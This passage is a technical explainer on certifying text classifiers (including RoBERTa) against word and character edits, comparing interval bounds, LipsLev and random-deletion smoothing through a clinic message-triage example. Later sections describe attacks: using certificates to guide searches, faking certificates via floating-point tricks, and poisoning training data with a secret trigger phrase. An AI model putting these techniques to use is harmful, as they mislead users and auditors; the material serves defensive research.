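Limiting replacements to one per message doesn't help much, because the changed word could be in any of the five positions, so the box has to allow any word at all five. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, such a box contains every text of the same length, including those in which every word has changed, and a proof would require the classifier to give all of them the same label.

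Limiting each word's replacements to a short list of synonyms keeps the box small. The proof covers replacements in all positions at once, so it needs no limit on how many words change. It does not cover replacements that aren't on the list.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues reduced the problem by building the box later in the network, after a pooling layer has combined all the positions into one list of numbers. The program takes the range of values that single replacements produce there and widens it to cover two or three replacements. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues report that this takes two runs of the network, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues say it takes more computation, because the early layers must process every text with one replacement.

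The box also can't represent insertions or deletions that change the number of words, because it has a range for each number at each position. A box for five words has no place for the sixth word in "severe che st pain since noon". Pooling solves this problem too, because it produces a list of the same size for texts of any length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used pooling to extend the method to all single-character edits, but the early layers then had to process every neighbour of the text. On news items this took 31.5 seconds per text, which was slower than running the whole classifier on every neighbour (29.1 seconds), and the slower method didn't give the exact answer as the full check did. They couldn't extend it to two edits, because the widening step is not valid for insertions and deletions.

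### Sensitivity bounds

The method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues developed, LipsLev, needs no list of replacements. It uses a limit on how much the margin can change per edit. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz constant. If g(x) is the margin of a text x and G is the constant, then

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × d(x, x′)

for every text x′, where d is the edit distance in characters. The certified radius is g(x) / G, rounded down. With a margin of 2.4 and a constant of 1, the radius is 2. Two edits leave a margin of at least 0.4, but three could bring it down to −0.6. If there are more than two labels, the program calculates a radius against each rival and keeps the smallest.

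The hard part is finding G for a whole network. LipsLev finds a limit for each layer and multiplies them. Here is a network that represents each character by one number between −0.3 and 0.5:

1. Replacing a character changes its number by at most 0.8. Inserting or deleting one adds or removes a number no larger than 0.5. The limit for this layer is the larger value, 0.8.
2. A convolutional layer slides a window along the text and computes a weighted sum in each position. Let the window hold two characters, with weights 0.7 and −0.3. Every character appears in two windows, once with each weight, so this layer multiplies a change by at most 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.
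3. A ReLU can't increase the difference between two numbers, so it adds nothing to the bound.
4. The network adds up the results from all windows. It multiplies the total by 1.0 to get the score for URGENT and by −0.25 to get the score for ROUTINE. The margin is therefore 1.25 times the total.

The product is 0.8 × 1.0 × 1.25 = 1.0 per edit.

LipsLev measures differences between layers with the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to lists of numbers. An inserted character moves the rest of the text one place along, so a position-by-position comparison would show a change at every later position. The ERP distance can leave a gap opposite the inserted item and match the items after it with their counterparts, so the shift itself adds nothing to the distance.

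Multiplying the layers' limits makes the bound cautious, because a change can reach the product only if the worst case occurs in every layer at once. If each of ten layers could magnify a change by at most 1.5 but the limit used for it was 2, the product would be 1,024 instead of about 58, and the radius would shrink accordingly. The networks in the experiments had only one convolutional layer.

The method computes a certificate in a single run of the network. On the news items, this took about 0.01 seconds per text, roughly 3,000 times faster than checking every neighbour one edit away. The table gives results for the version of each classifier with the highest certified accuracy at two edits.

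| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at one edit | Certified by intervals at one edit | Certified by LipsLev at one edit | Certified by LipsLev at two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake news (Fake-News) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
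| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 69.57% | 61.00% | 47.30% | 28.73% | 6.80% |

The fake-news figures look excellent but come from only 50 texts. LipsLev did better than intervals on news topics and much worse on long film reviews, so neither method always gives the tighter bound. On news topics and short film reviews, longer texts were more robust and easier to certify.

Clean accuracies are low for these tasks. An ordinary RoBERTa model labels 94.84% of AG-News items correctly, about 20 percentage points more than the LipsLev classifier.

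### The price of low sensitivity

Most of the loss comes from the training that makes the bound small. Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide the output of each layer by its limit during training, which keeps the constant at or below 1. This helps because the network has to learn large margins under that restriction. Applying the same division after training would achieve nothing, because the margins would shrink by the same factor as the bound.

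They also tried a penalty on high sensitivity, which leaves the network free to exceed 1. These are the results on short film reviews, from a separate experiment:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Bound per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 129.1 |
| Weak penalty | 86.2% | 0.0% | 37.7 |
| Medium penalty | 81.6% | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Strong penalty | 57.5% | 34.1% | 0.1 |
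| Each layer divided by its limit | 66.6% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

The network with the strong penalty seems to have by far the best certified accuracy, but it is only slightly more accurate than a program that gives every review the same label. That program would be right 55.7% of the time, and no edit could change its answer. A clinic that compared suppliers on certified accuracy alone could buy a classifier like this network.

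LipsLev covers only convolutional networks. Most current language models are transformers, whose sensitivity has no finite limit in general, so there is no finite value to use in the product. They also use subword tokenizers, so a bound would have to account for how a wrong letter changes the tokens.

### Random deletion

Random deletion works with any classifier because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. *RS-Del* introduced random deletion for detecting malicious software, and *CERT-ED*, by Huang, Marchant and colleagues, adapted it to text and to more than two labels.

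The method is a form of randomized smoothing. A program makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes each word of each copy with probability p, independently of the others. An ordinary classifier then labels every copy. A label's score is the share of copies that receive it, and the label with the highest score is the answer. The classifier has to be trained on texts with missing words, since one trained on complete texts usually performs badly on fragments.

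The proof is easiest for replaced words. Let x be a text, and let x′ be the same text with r words replaced. Suppose the program deletes the same positions from both:

1. With probability p^r, it deletes all r changed positions. The two copies are then identical, so the classifier gives them the same label.
2. In all other cases, the labels might differ. These cases have a total probability of 1 − p^r, so no label's score can change by more than that.
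3. In the worst case, the top label loses 1 − p^r and the runner-up gains the same amount. The answer therefore stays the same if the top score exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2(1 − p^r).
4. Rearranging gives p^r > (2 + runner-up score − top score) / 2.

The certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this. In the form that Huang, Marchant and colleagues give, it is

r = ⌊log_p((2 + runner-up score − top score) / 2)⌋,

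where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With p = 0.9 and scores of 0.95 and 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.55. Its logarithm to base 0.9 is 5.67, which rounds down to a radius of 5. Five replacements can change each score by at most 0.41, so the top label keeps a score of at least 0.54. Six replacements could change each score by 0.47, enough to reverse their order.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius. At a deletion rate of 90%, scores of 1 and 0 make the expression 0.5 and the logarithm 6.58, so the certificate can cover at most 6 edits. The maximum is 3 edits at a rate of 80% and 13 at 95%.

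The radius for replacements also covers insertions and deletions, even though the program only deletes. If someone adds words to the message, the program often deletes them, and what remains could also have come from the original. *RS-Del* explains that the random changes don't have to match the attacker's edits, because two similar texts only have to produce similar collections of copies.

An attacker who can only remove words is easier to resist. Suppose the scores are again 0.95 for URGENT and 0.05 for ROUTINE, and the attacker removes 21 words from a long message. The copies of the shortened message are the same as the copies of the original in which all 21 words are missing, and these make up 0.9^21, or 10.9%, of the original's copies. At most 5% of the original's copies were labelled ROUTINE, so at most 5 / 10.9, or 46%, of the shortened message's copies can be, and URGENT keeps the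 majority. The radius against removals is 21 words, compared with five for edits of any kind.

In practice, the program has to estimate the scores from a sample. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 4,000 to calculate the radius. They calculated it from a lower limit for the top score and an upper limit for the runner-up's score, so that the certificate holds with 95% confidence. If 95% of 4,000 copies vote URGENT, the lower limit is about 0.943 and the radius is still 5. With the same share of 100 copies, the limit falls to about 0.887 and the radius to 4.

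### Why a five-word message is hard to certify

If the clinic used a deletion rate of 90%, then 59% of the copies of "severe chest pain since noon" would be empty. Every empty copy gets the same label, so that label would win the vote for any five-word message.

A lower rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the classifier returns URGENT if at least one of "severe", "chest" and "pain" remains, and ROUTINE otherwise. The score for ROUTINE is then p³, and the formula gives a radius of at least 1 only if 0.5 + p³ ≤ p. No value of p satisfies this. To get that radius, the message would need at least five words that are each enough on their own for the classifier to return URGENT.

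The adjustable thresholds in *RS-Del* can make certificates possible for one of the two labels. Suppose the clinic treats a message as urgent if more than 20% of the copies get that label. With a deletion rate of 60%, the chest-pain message has an URGENT score of 0.784. One edit can lower it by at most 0.4, to 0.384, which is still above the threshold, so the message has a certificate of radius 1. But one edit could also raise a routine message's URGENT score by as much as 0.4, well past the threshold, so no ROUTINE label could ever be certified. The clinic would also get more false alarms. It may accept both drawbacks, since it needs certificates mainly for urgent messages.

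A five-word message has only 32 possible copies, so the program can classify all of them and calculate the exact scores, leaving no chance of sampling error in the certificate. This is impossible for a 228-word message, because the number of copies has 69 digits.

### Results on longer texts

Huang, Marchant and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with a RoBERTa classifier and counted edits in words. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

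| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy without deletion | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy with deletion | Median radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 38 | 94.84% | 80% | 93.33% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 93.47% | 90% | 88.26% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 98.02% | 90% | 97.81% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 99.16% | 90% | 98.28% | 6 | 6 |
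| Satirical news (SatNews) | 385 | 94.22% | 95% | 92.07% | 8 | 13 |

For spam and unreliable news, the median radius is the largest that the chosen deletion rate allows, and a higher rate gives larger radii. At a 95% deletion rate, the median radius for spam rises to 10 words with no loss of accuracy. At 99%, it reaches 25 words, but clean accuracy falls to 84.19%.

The film reviews are about as long as the spam messages but have a much smaller median radius. Spam tends to contain many clues, so a tenth of the words is usually enough to recognise it. The verdict of a film review may depend on a single adjective, or on a "not" that the program deletes in nine copies out of ten.

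The news items are so short that a 99% deletion rate leaves about two thirds of the copies of an average item empty. Accuracy then falls to 25.05%, about what guessing among four topics would achieve.

In malware detection, *RS-Del* reached a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. With equal thresholds for the two labels, that radius requires a deletion rate of at least 99.46%. At that rate, a million-byte program file would still keep about 5,400 bytes.

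RanMASK, an earlier method, masks randomly chosen words instead of deleting them. The copies keep their original length, so its certificates cover only replacements. Huang, Marchant and colleagues found that RanMASK had lower clean accuracy than *CERT-ED* on the four datasets with longer texts, with an equal or slightly smaller median radius. On the short news items, at a rate of 90%, RanMASK was slightly more accurate and had a median radius of 4, compared with 3 for *CERT-ED*, possibly because masks preserve the positions of the remaining words, which helps when few are left.

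Other methods replace words with random alternatives. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that clean accuracy for one of these, SAFER, had to fall from 96% to 82% to gain some extra robustness. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews against word substitutions. These figures aren't comparable with the radii in the table because they don't cover insertions or deletions.

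### Deletion rates that depend on length

A fixed deletion rate suits texts of average length best. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues therefore raise the rate for longer texts. Their rule keeps about the same number of words, k, in every long text:

deletion rate = the larger of p_min and 1 − k / (number of words),

where p_min is the lowest rate the service allows. For spam, with p_min at 90%, they set k to 23. A message of 460 words then has a deletion rate of 95%, which raises the largest possible radius from 6 to about 13. A message of 115 words would have a rate of 80% by the second part of the rule, but the minimum keeps it at 90% so that short texts don't lose their certificates.

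The simple formula for the radius no longer works, because an inserted word changes the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate. Instead, the program calculates the worst scores that any classifier with the observed votes could have after a given number of insertions, deletions and replacements. It tries every combination of edits at radius 1, then at radius 2, and so on until one could change the label.

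A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best value of k for each group. The table shows clean accuracy, with the mean certified radius, measured in words, in brackets.

| Dataset | CERT-ED at 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 58.57% (0.75) | 56.98% (0.99) | 56.22% (0.77) |
| IMDB | 88.26% (2.35) | 87.99% (2.86) | 88.06% (2.77) |
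| SpamAssassin | 97.81% (5.03) | 97.73% (6.25) | 96.93% (12.35) |
| LUN | 98.20% (4.94) | 97.88% (5.65) | 95.09% (10.69) |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also describe the improvement as an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers. Thirty orders of magnitude amount to about five more word edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by millions. For a spam message of average length and a vocabulary of 50,265 words, the seventh edit multiplies the number by about 3 million and the eleventh by about 2 million.

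The mean radius for spam rose by more than seven words. Longer messages probably gained the most, which would raise the mean more than the median.

The size of the gain also depends on the comparison, which is with *CERT-ED* at a deletion rate of 90%, where the median spam message was already at the ceiling. At a fixed rate of 95%, Huang, Marchant and colleagues had reported a median of about 10^67 texts for spam, compared with almost 10^73 for AdaptDel+. That difference amounts to roughly one word edit, and the fixed rate had slightly higher clean accuracy (97.81% against 96.93%). A service whose messages are all of similar length could get most of the benefit by choosing a better fixed rate.

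### Why radii are hard to compare

The table lists what each certificate covers. "Certain" means the proof has no chance of error, and "95%" is the confidence level used in the experiments.

| Method | Permitted edits | Unit | Strength of the proof | Type of model | Typical radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds with synonym lists | replacements from a list | words | certain | networks with few layers | all positions at once |
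| Interval bounds on keyboard slips | replacements by a neighbouring key | characters | certain | networks with few layers | up to 3 in the tests |
| LipsLev | insertions, deletions, replacements | characters | certain | convolutional networks | 0 to 2 |
| RanMASK | replacements by any word | words | 95% | any | median of 2 to 7 |
| CERT-ED | insertions, deletions, replacements | words | 95% | any | median of 2 to 8 |
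| AdaptDel and AdaptDel+ | insertions, deletions, replacements | words | 95% | any | mean of 0.8 to 12.4 |

A radius in words can't be compared directly with a radius in characters, so a radius of 6 words isn't three times as good as a radius of 2 characters. One word edit can replace "pain" with any string, which may take dozens of character edits. But a certificate of radius 1 in words doesn't cover a stray space that splits "chest" into "che st".

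A radius in words can be converted to a radius in characters. One character edit changes at most two words, which happens when it splits a word or joins two, so a radius of 2 words covers any single character edit and a radius of 6 covers any three. This holds even for misspelt words that appear in no vocabulary, because the proof for random deletion doesn't depend on what the changed words are. A radius in characters can't be converted to one in words, because one word edit can change any number of characters.

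The conversion allows a rough comparison on the news items. At a deletion rate of 80%, *CERT-ED* had a median radius of 2 words, so at least half of the items had a certificate that covers any single character edit. It mislabelled 6.67% of the items, so at least 43% were both correctly labelled and certified, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev at one character edit. LipsLev's proofs are certain and take one run of a small network, while *CERT-ED* needs 5,000 runs of a much larger one for each text and allows a 5% chance of error.

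## What does a certificate promise about one message, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a patient sends the clinic a 200-word message about chest pain, and the software displays "URGENT, radius 2 words, confidence 95%". The software used random deletion, which takes a vote over many copies of the message with words missing.

- "URGENT" is the label that wins this vote. The underlying classifier might give the complete message a different label.
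- "Radius 2 words" means that every text within two word edits of the message gets the same label. With a vocabulary of 50,265 words, there are about 200 trillion such texts.
- "Confidence 95%" means that the method had at most a 5% chance of issuing an invalid certificate for this message.

The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is. *RS-Del* allows for an attacker who knows the classifier, the certification method and the source of randomness, and has unlimited computing power.

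### A wrong label can have a certificate

The proof compares a message's label with the labels of its neighbours. It doesn't use the correct label, so it works equally well when the system's label is wrong. If the system marks "left arm numb since breakfast" ROUTINE and certifies that label at radius 2, a patient who sends the message again with "please help" at the end will get ROUTINE again.

Attackers can cause such errors on purpose. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes an attack that makes large but visually subtle changes to images. Certified classifiers mislabelled the altered images and issued strong certificates for the wrong labels. These certificates were valid because the classifiers gave each altered image's neighbours the same wrong label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the certified radius around the wrong label.

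Published radii can give the impression that a radius above zero means a correct label, because researchers know the right labels. When Huang and colleagues evaluated *AdaptDel*, they assigned a radius of zero to every text that the classifier got wrong. The clinic's software can't do this for a new message, so it would display the full radius next to a wrong label. Large radii may still go with correct labels more often than small ones do, and the clinic could check this on past messages. But it would learn little from that check about messages designed to mislead the classifier.

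### If someone altered the message on the way

The clinic sees only the text that arrives, which may differ from what the patient wrote. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues therefore centre the certificate on the received text and cover every original that an attacker could have turned into that text with up to r edits. If the received message has a radius of 2 words and the original differs from it by at most two word edits, the same system would have given the original the same label.

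The certificate doesn't show whether this condition holds. Cullen, Liu, Montague and colleagues (2023) point out in *Et Tu Certifications* that certification can't distinguish clean inputs from altered ones, because altered inputs can have certificates too. For example, an attacker who changes ten words may produce a text with a radius of 2 and the wrong label.

An attacker can also reduce the radius without changing the label. The message in the earlier example had an URGENT score of 0.95, a deletion rate of 90% and a radius of 5. The table shows the worst that each number of word edits could do to it if the software could calculate the scores exactly.

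| Word edits by the attacker | Lowest possible URGENT score | Radius of the altered text at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0 |

After five edits, the label is still URGENT, as the original certificate guarantees, but the altered message may have no useful certificate of its own. If the clinic has a nurse read every uncertified message, the attacker has only taken a few minutes of her time. But if the clinic treats uncertified messages as routine, the attacker has delayed an urgent message without changing its label.

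When the vote is close, the software may also pick the wrong winner. The certificate applies to the label that would win if the software classified every possible copy, but in practice it classifies only a sample. With a true score of 0.54, a sample of 1,000 copies gives the wrong winner about 0.5% of the time, and a sample of 100 does so about 20% of the time.

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) let the system abstain when the vote is too close. On a large set of images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker could force it to abstain often with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. Requiring a wider lead throughout the radius would prevent this, but the radius would be smaller.

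The clinic has a reason to hide the radius from senders. A sender who knows the radius is 2 can skip every text with one or two edits and start searching at three. Cullen and colleagues built an attack that uses certificates in its search. That attack found minimal successful changes 74% more often than comparable attacks.

### When the direction of the edits matters

The distance between two texts is the same in both directions if the attacker can insert, delete and replace words, but not if the attacker can only insert or only delete, as Huang and colleagues point out in *AdaptDel*. A spammer might add harmless words to an advertisement but be unwilling to remove any. The filter receives the longer text, so its certificate has to cover the shorter texts the spammer could have started from.

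This can change the radius a lot. The next table applies the formulas in *CERT-ED* to a text with scores of 0.95 and 0.05 at a deletion rate of 90%.

| What the attacker may do | Radius around the received text | Radius around the original |
|---|---|---|
| Only add words | 21 | 6 |
| Only remove words | 6 | 21 |
| Add, remove and replace words | 5 | 5 |

A mail filter certifies messages as it receives them, so the middle column applies. A platform that certifies a known false story before anyone alters it needs the last column. A supplier who quotes a radius of 21 should state the direction and the permitted edits, because the certificate covers only up to five edits if a spammer also replaces a word.

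### What 95% confidence means

The software's sample of copies can by chance contain too many votes for URGENT, which may make the calculated radius too large. At a 95% confidence level, the chance of an invalid certificate is at most 5% for each message. A clinic that processes 10,000 messages would therefore get at most 500 invalid certificates on average.

The 5% applies to all the messages the software processes. If only 2,000 of the 10,000 get a radius of at least 1, all 500 invalid certificates could in theory be among them, so a quarter of the useful certificates would be invalid.

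The confidence level describes the method before it draws a sample. Once the software has issued a certificate, it is either valid or invalid. Voráček (2024) stresses in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that confidence intervals give no guarantee about any single estimate once the sample is drawn.

For the same reason, the clinic can't run the method repeatedly and keep the best result. In 20 runs at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one invalid certificate could be as high as 64%. Voráček proposes confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the software checks its results, so the software can stop as soon as it has enough copies.

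The real rate of invalid certificates is usually well below 5%, for three reasons:

- The method rounds the radius down. In the example with a true score of 0.95, the message would wrongly get a radius of 6 only if about 3,890 of 4,000 copies voted URGENT. The expected number is 3,800, and the chance of such a large excess is less than one in a billion. The risk gets close to 5% only for messages whose true score is just below a threshold.
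- The usual confidence interval, called Clopper–Pearson, is cautious. If a message's true score is above about 0.999, a sample of 4,000 copies can't lead to an overestimate, because even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of about 0.999. Voráček offers a randomized interval that removes this excess caution and gives slightly larger radii.
- The proof assumes the worst classifier that could have produced the scores. The clinic's classifier will probably do better, so a radius based on an overestimated score may still be correct.

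None of this gives the clinic a figure it can rely on. If the clinic needs a lower error rate, it can reduce the permitted rate, α. The width of the confidence interval is roughly proportional to √(log(1/α) / n), where n is the number of copies, so n only has to grow slowly, in proportion to log(1/α), to keep the same width.

| Confidence level | Most invalid certificates to expect in 10,000 messages | Copies needed for the same width |
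|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 4,000 |
| 99.9% | 10 | about 9,200 |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | about 18,400 |

When the vote is clear, a stricter confidence level may not reduce the radius. In the earlier example, where 95% of 4,000 copies vote URGENT, the strictest level in the table lowers the limit for the score only from about 0.94 to about 0.93, and the radius stays at 5. Cohen and colleagues found that the confidence level had little effect on certified accuracy for images. They used 99.9%, and there is little reason to use 95% for a safety-critical text classifier.

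Deterministic certificates, such as those from interval bounds and LipsLev, don't use sampling, so they have no confidence level. They can still fail for the reasons below.

### What voids a certificate

A certificate applies to one exact system, including every step from receiving the text to assigning the label. If the supplier retrains the classifier, all earlier certificates no longer apply, even if accuracy stays the same. This hardly matters to a clinic that computes a new certificate for each message, but a platform that has stored the certificate for a false story must compute it again.

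A change in how the software splits text can also make a radius misleading. *CERT-ED* deletes whole words, so its radius counts word edits. If the supplier switched to deleting the classifier's own tokens, the radius would count token edits instead. In the earlier subword tokenizer example, "chest" was one token and "chesr" was four, so that typo is one word edit but four token edits. A radius of 2 tokens would not cover it.

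Preprocessing can turn one edit into two. Suppose the software cuts every message to its first 200 words and then computes the certificate. If someone inserts a word at the beginning of a 300-word message, the new word enters the shortened text and the old 200th word drops out. A radius of 2 for the shortened text therefore covers only one inserted word in the full message. A spelling corrector that uses context could turn one edit into even more, because one changed word may alter its corrections to several others.

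A supplier can also certify one system and run another. Randomized smoothing certifies the vote, not the underlying classifier. A supplier might certify the vote in tests and then, to save time, run the classifier once on each complete message. The certificates would then not apply to the labels the clinic receives.

The classifier must also treat every copy the same way, regardless of the order in which it processes them. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, describe a classifier that returns one label for its first million inputs and the other label from then on. If certification uses those first million inputs, the vote is unanimous but the certificate is worthless.

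### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In single precision, a common number format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 because the computer rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24, while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of additions can also change a result, and on parallel hardware this order may vary from run to run.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a proof can be correct for the mathematical network but wrong for the one a computer runs. They also built networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but can switch their labels when they detect a particular hardware or software environment. All the verification methods they tested, including ones based on interval bounds, were vulnerable.

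Voráček and Hein found a similar problem in the smoothing used for images, which adds random noise to numbers. They wrote a very simple classifier that recognises the traces of rounding around one chosen number. The method certified a radius of 1.26 around that number, although the label changed at a distance of about 0.8. They extended the trick to an image classifier that had certificates of radius 3 for each of 1,000 test images, although every image had a neighbour within distance 1 with a different label. They warn that a company could fake certificates for a test set it knows in advance, much as car makers cheated in diesel emissions tests.

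Random deletion avoids this problem because it removes words and adds no noise to numbers. Its proof holds for any classifier that treats identical fragments the same way, whichever message they come from, so rounding inside the classifier doesn't invalidate the proof.

For methods that calculate bounds from the weights, rounding is probably a small risk if the supplier is honest. Voráček and Hein estimate the rounding errors in networks with limited sensitivity at around 10^-8. Since LipsLev rounds its radius down, an error of this size matters only when the unrounded radius is almost exactly a whole number. The most striking failures came from networks that researchers had designed to fail. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes further attacks of this kind and reports that no certified system was known to be in use at the time, so this evidence comes from laboratories.

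A clinic that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust should take the risk from rounding error more seriously. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how an attacker can manipulate a network so that a verifier accepts it. It suggests quantized networks as one remedy, because they restrict numbers to a small set of values and can avoid the rounding problem. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit.

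### Why certified accuracy may not carry over

Certified accuracy is an average over a test set. If the clinic's software certifies each new message separately, those certificates remain valid even when new messages differ from the test set, but the share of messages that get a correct label and a useful radius can fall.

A change in message length alone can change a classifier's certified accuracy. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues divided test texts into four groups by length and found higher certified accuracy for longer texts. Suppose a clinic's classifier has a certified accuracy of 80% on long messages and 20% on short ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives 50%. If a new phone app leads patients to write more briefly and 80% of messages become short, certified accuracy drops to 32%, even though the classifier is the same.

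New topics, another language or a different group of patients could have similar effects. *RS-Del* warns that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness may differ for other datasets and models, and that smoothing can affect some labels more than others. The figure for urgent messages could therefore be low even if the average is high.

The test result also contains some of the sampling error described above. Cohen and colleagues call it "approximate" certified accuracy because a few of the certificates may be invalid. They consider the difference from the true certified accuracy negligible at a strict confidence level. At 95% confidence, a reported accuracy of 80% could in the worst case be about 75%.

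The clinic can monitor the radii of incoming messages without knowing the right labels. A sudden fall in the radii would suggest that the messages have changed. Staff have to read a sample to find out whether the classifier's labels are still correct.

### What lies outside the radius

A certificate of radius 2 gives no guarantee about a text with three changed words, and a paraphrase usually changes many more. In the malware experiments in *RS-Del*, attackers could make unlimited edits, and four of the six attacks went well beyond the distance the method could certify.

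Smoothing can still help against larger changes. Huang and colleagues attacked *CERT-ED* with the synonym attack TextFooler. On film reviews, accuracy under attack was 54.0%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. On spam, it was 95.5%, compared with 36.2%. These figures may be too favourable to smoothing, because the researchers counted an attack as failed if it had not succeeded within ten minutes, and a smoothed classifier takes longer to query, so the attack can try fewer changes in that time. A better attack could also lower the figures, since they are test results and not guarantees.

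Poisoned training data is another gap. An attacker who can add training examples might train the classifier to mark all messages about chest pain ROUTINE, and the software could then certify these wrong labels with large radii. The attacker might instead train it to return ROUTINE whenever a secret phrase appears. If the phrase is a single word, a valid certificate of radius 1 for an URGENT message rules out this attack on that message, because it covers inserting the word. A certificate of radius 2 does not cover inserting a five-word phrase.

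A certificate also doesn't cover failures elsewhere in the service. A web form might cut off the last line before the message reaches the software, or a correct URGENT alert might go to the inbox of a nurse who is on holiday.

For the patient's message, "URGENT, radius 2 words, confidence 95%" comes down to this:

| Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|
| Every text within two word edits gets URGENT from the same system. | URGENT is the right label. |
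| If the original is within two word edits of the received text, it would also have received URGENT. | The message arrived unaltered, or with no more than two word edits. |
| The label withstands any choice of up to two word edits, however clever the attacker. | The label survives a third edit or a paraphrase. |
| An altered copy within the radius keeps its label. | The altered copy gets a certificate of its own, or a small sample of votes shows its label correctly. |
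| The method had at most a 5% chance of issuing an invalid certificate for this message. | This particular certificate is valid. |
| The proof applies to the exact system that the supplier certified, if its assumptions about arithmetic and sampling hold. | It applies after a change to the model, tokenizer or preprocessing, or to the classifier without the vote. |
| The radius applies to this message. | Other messages will get the same radius, or certified accuracy will stay at its test level. |
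| The system returns the same label throughout the radius. | The training data was free of poison, the software received the whole message, or anyone acts on the label. |

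## Should every nearby text keep the same label?

The clinic's certificate guarantees that every text within two word edits of an urgent message gets the label URGENT, but that label is wrong for some of those texts. Changing one letter turns "patient is not suicidal" into "patient is now suicidal". If a classifier for self-harm risk has a certificate of radius 1 for either sentence, it gives both the same label, so it must mislabel one of them.

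Certificates are useful only if small edits don't change the correct label. Most typing errors, such as "pian" for "pain", don't change it, but the proof doesn't establish this.

### A limit on the radii

Let x and y be two texts with different right labels, d edits apart. If the classifier labels both correctly, with certified radii r and s, then

r + s ≤ d − 1.

To see why, suppose r + s were at least d, and we changed x into y one edit at a time. If r is less than d, the text after r edits is within r edits of x, and at most s edits remain, so it is also within s edits of y. It would need both labels, which is impossible. If r is at least d, y itself is within r edits of x and would need both labels. This limit depends only on the texts and their right labels, so a better classifier can't remove it.

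| Pair with different right labels | Character edits | Word edits | Largest sum of radii in characters | Largest sum of radii in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "patient is not suicidal" / "patient is now suicidal" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "take 5 mg" / "take 50 mg" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "no fever" / "fever" | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "no chest pain since noon" / "severe chest pain since noon" | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

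A radius of zero is therefore sometimes correct. The right radius also depends on whether changes are counted in letters or words. A classifier that labels both texts in the last pair correctly could be certified against a few wrong letters, but not against a single wrong word.

The limit also affects certified accuracy. If a test set consisted entirely of such pairs, each d edits apart, at most one text in each pair could be both correctly labelled and certified at a radius of d/2 or more, so certified accuracy at that radius could not exceed 50%.

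A long message can often change by more words than a short one and still have the same correct label. If a patient describes chest pain, breathlessness and a numb arm in 200 words, inserting "no" before "chest pain" probably doesn't make the message routine.

### Classifiers that are too stable

Excessive invariance means that a classifier keeps its answer when the right answer changes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated it in image classifiers in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered handwritten digits so that people would read a different digit, but changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program altered 100 images and one of the researchers altered 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled digits from both sets.

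One of the classifiers was proven to be at least 87% accurate under changes of this size. It agreed with the human labels on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original labels still applied. People clearly saw a different digit in 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones, and the classifier almost always kept its old answer.

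Making classifiers more robust made this problem worse. When images were changed by at most 0.3 per pixel so that people read them as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the new digit 33% of the time, while two robust networks never did. Even networks trained to resist only very small changes did worse than the ordinary one, so choosing a small radius may not avoid the problem.

These results come from images, but random deletion has a similar effect on text. At a deletion rate of 90%, nine out of ten copies of "I have no chest pain" lose the "no" and become indistinguishable from copies of "I have chest pain". Inserting "no" can therefore change each label's score by at most 0.1, however well the underlying classifier handles negation. If URGENT leads by more than 0.2 without the "no", it remains the top label when "no" is added.

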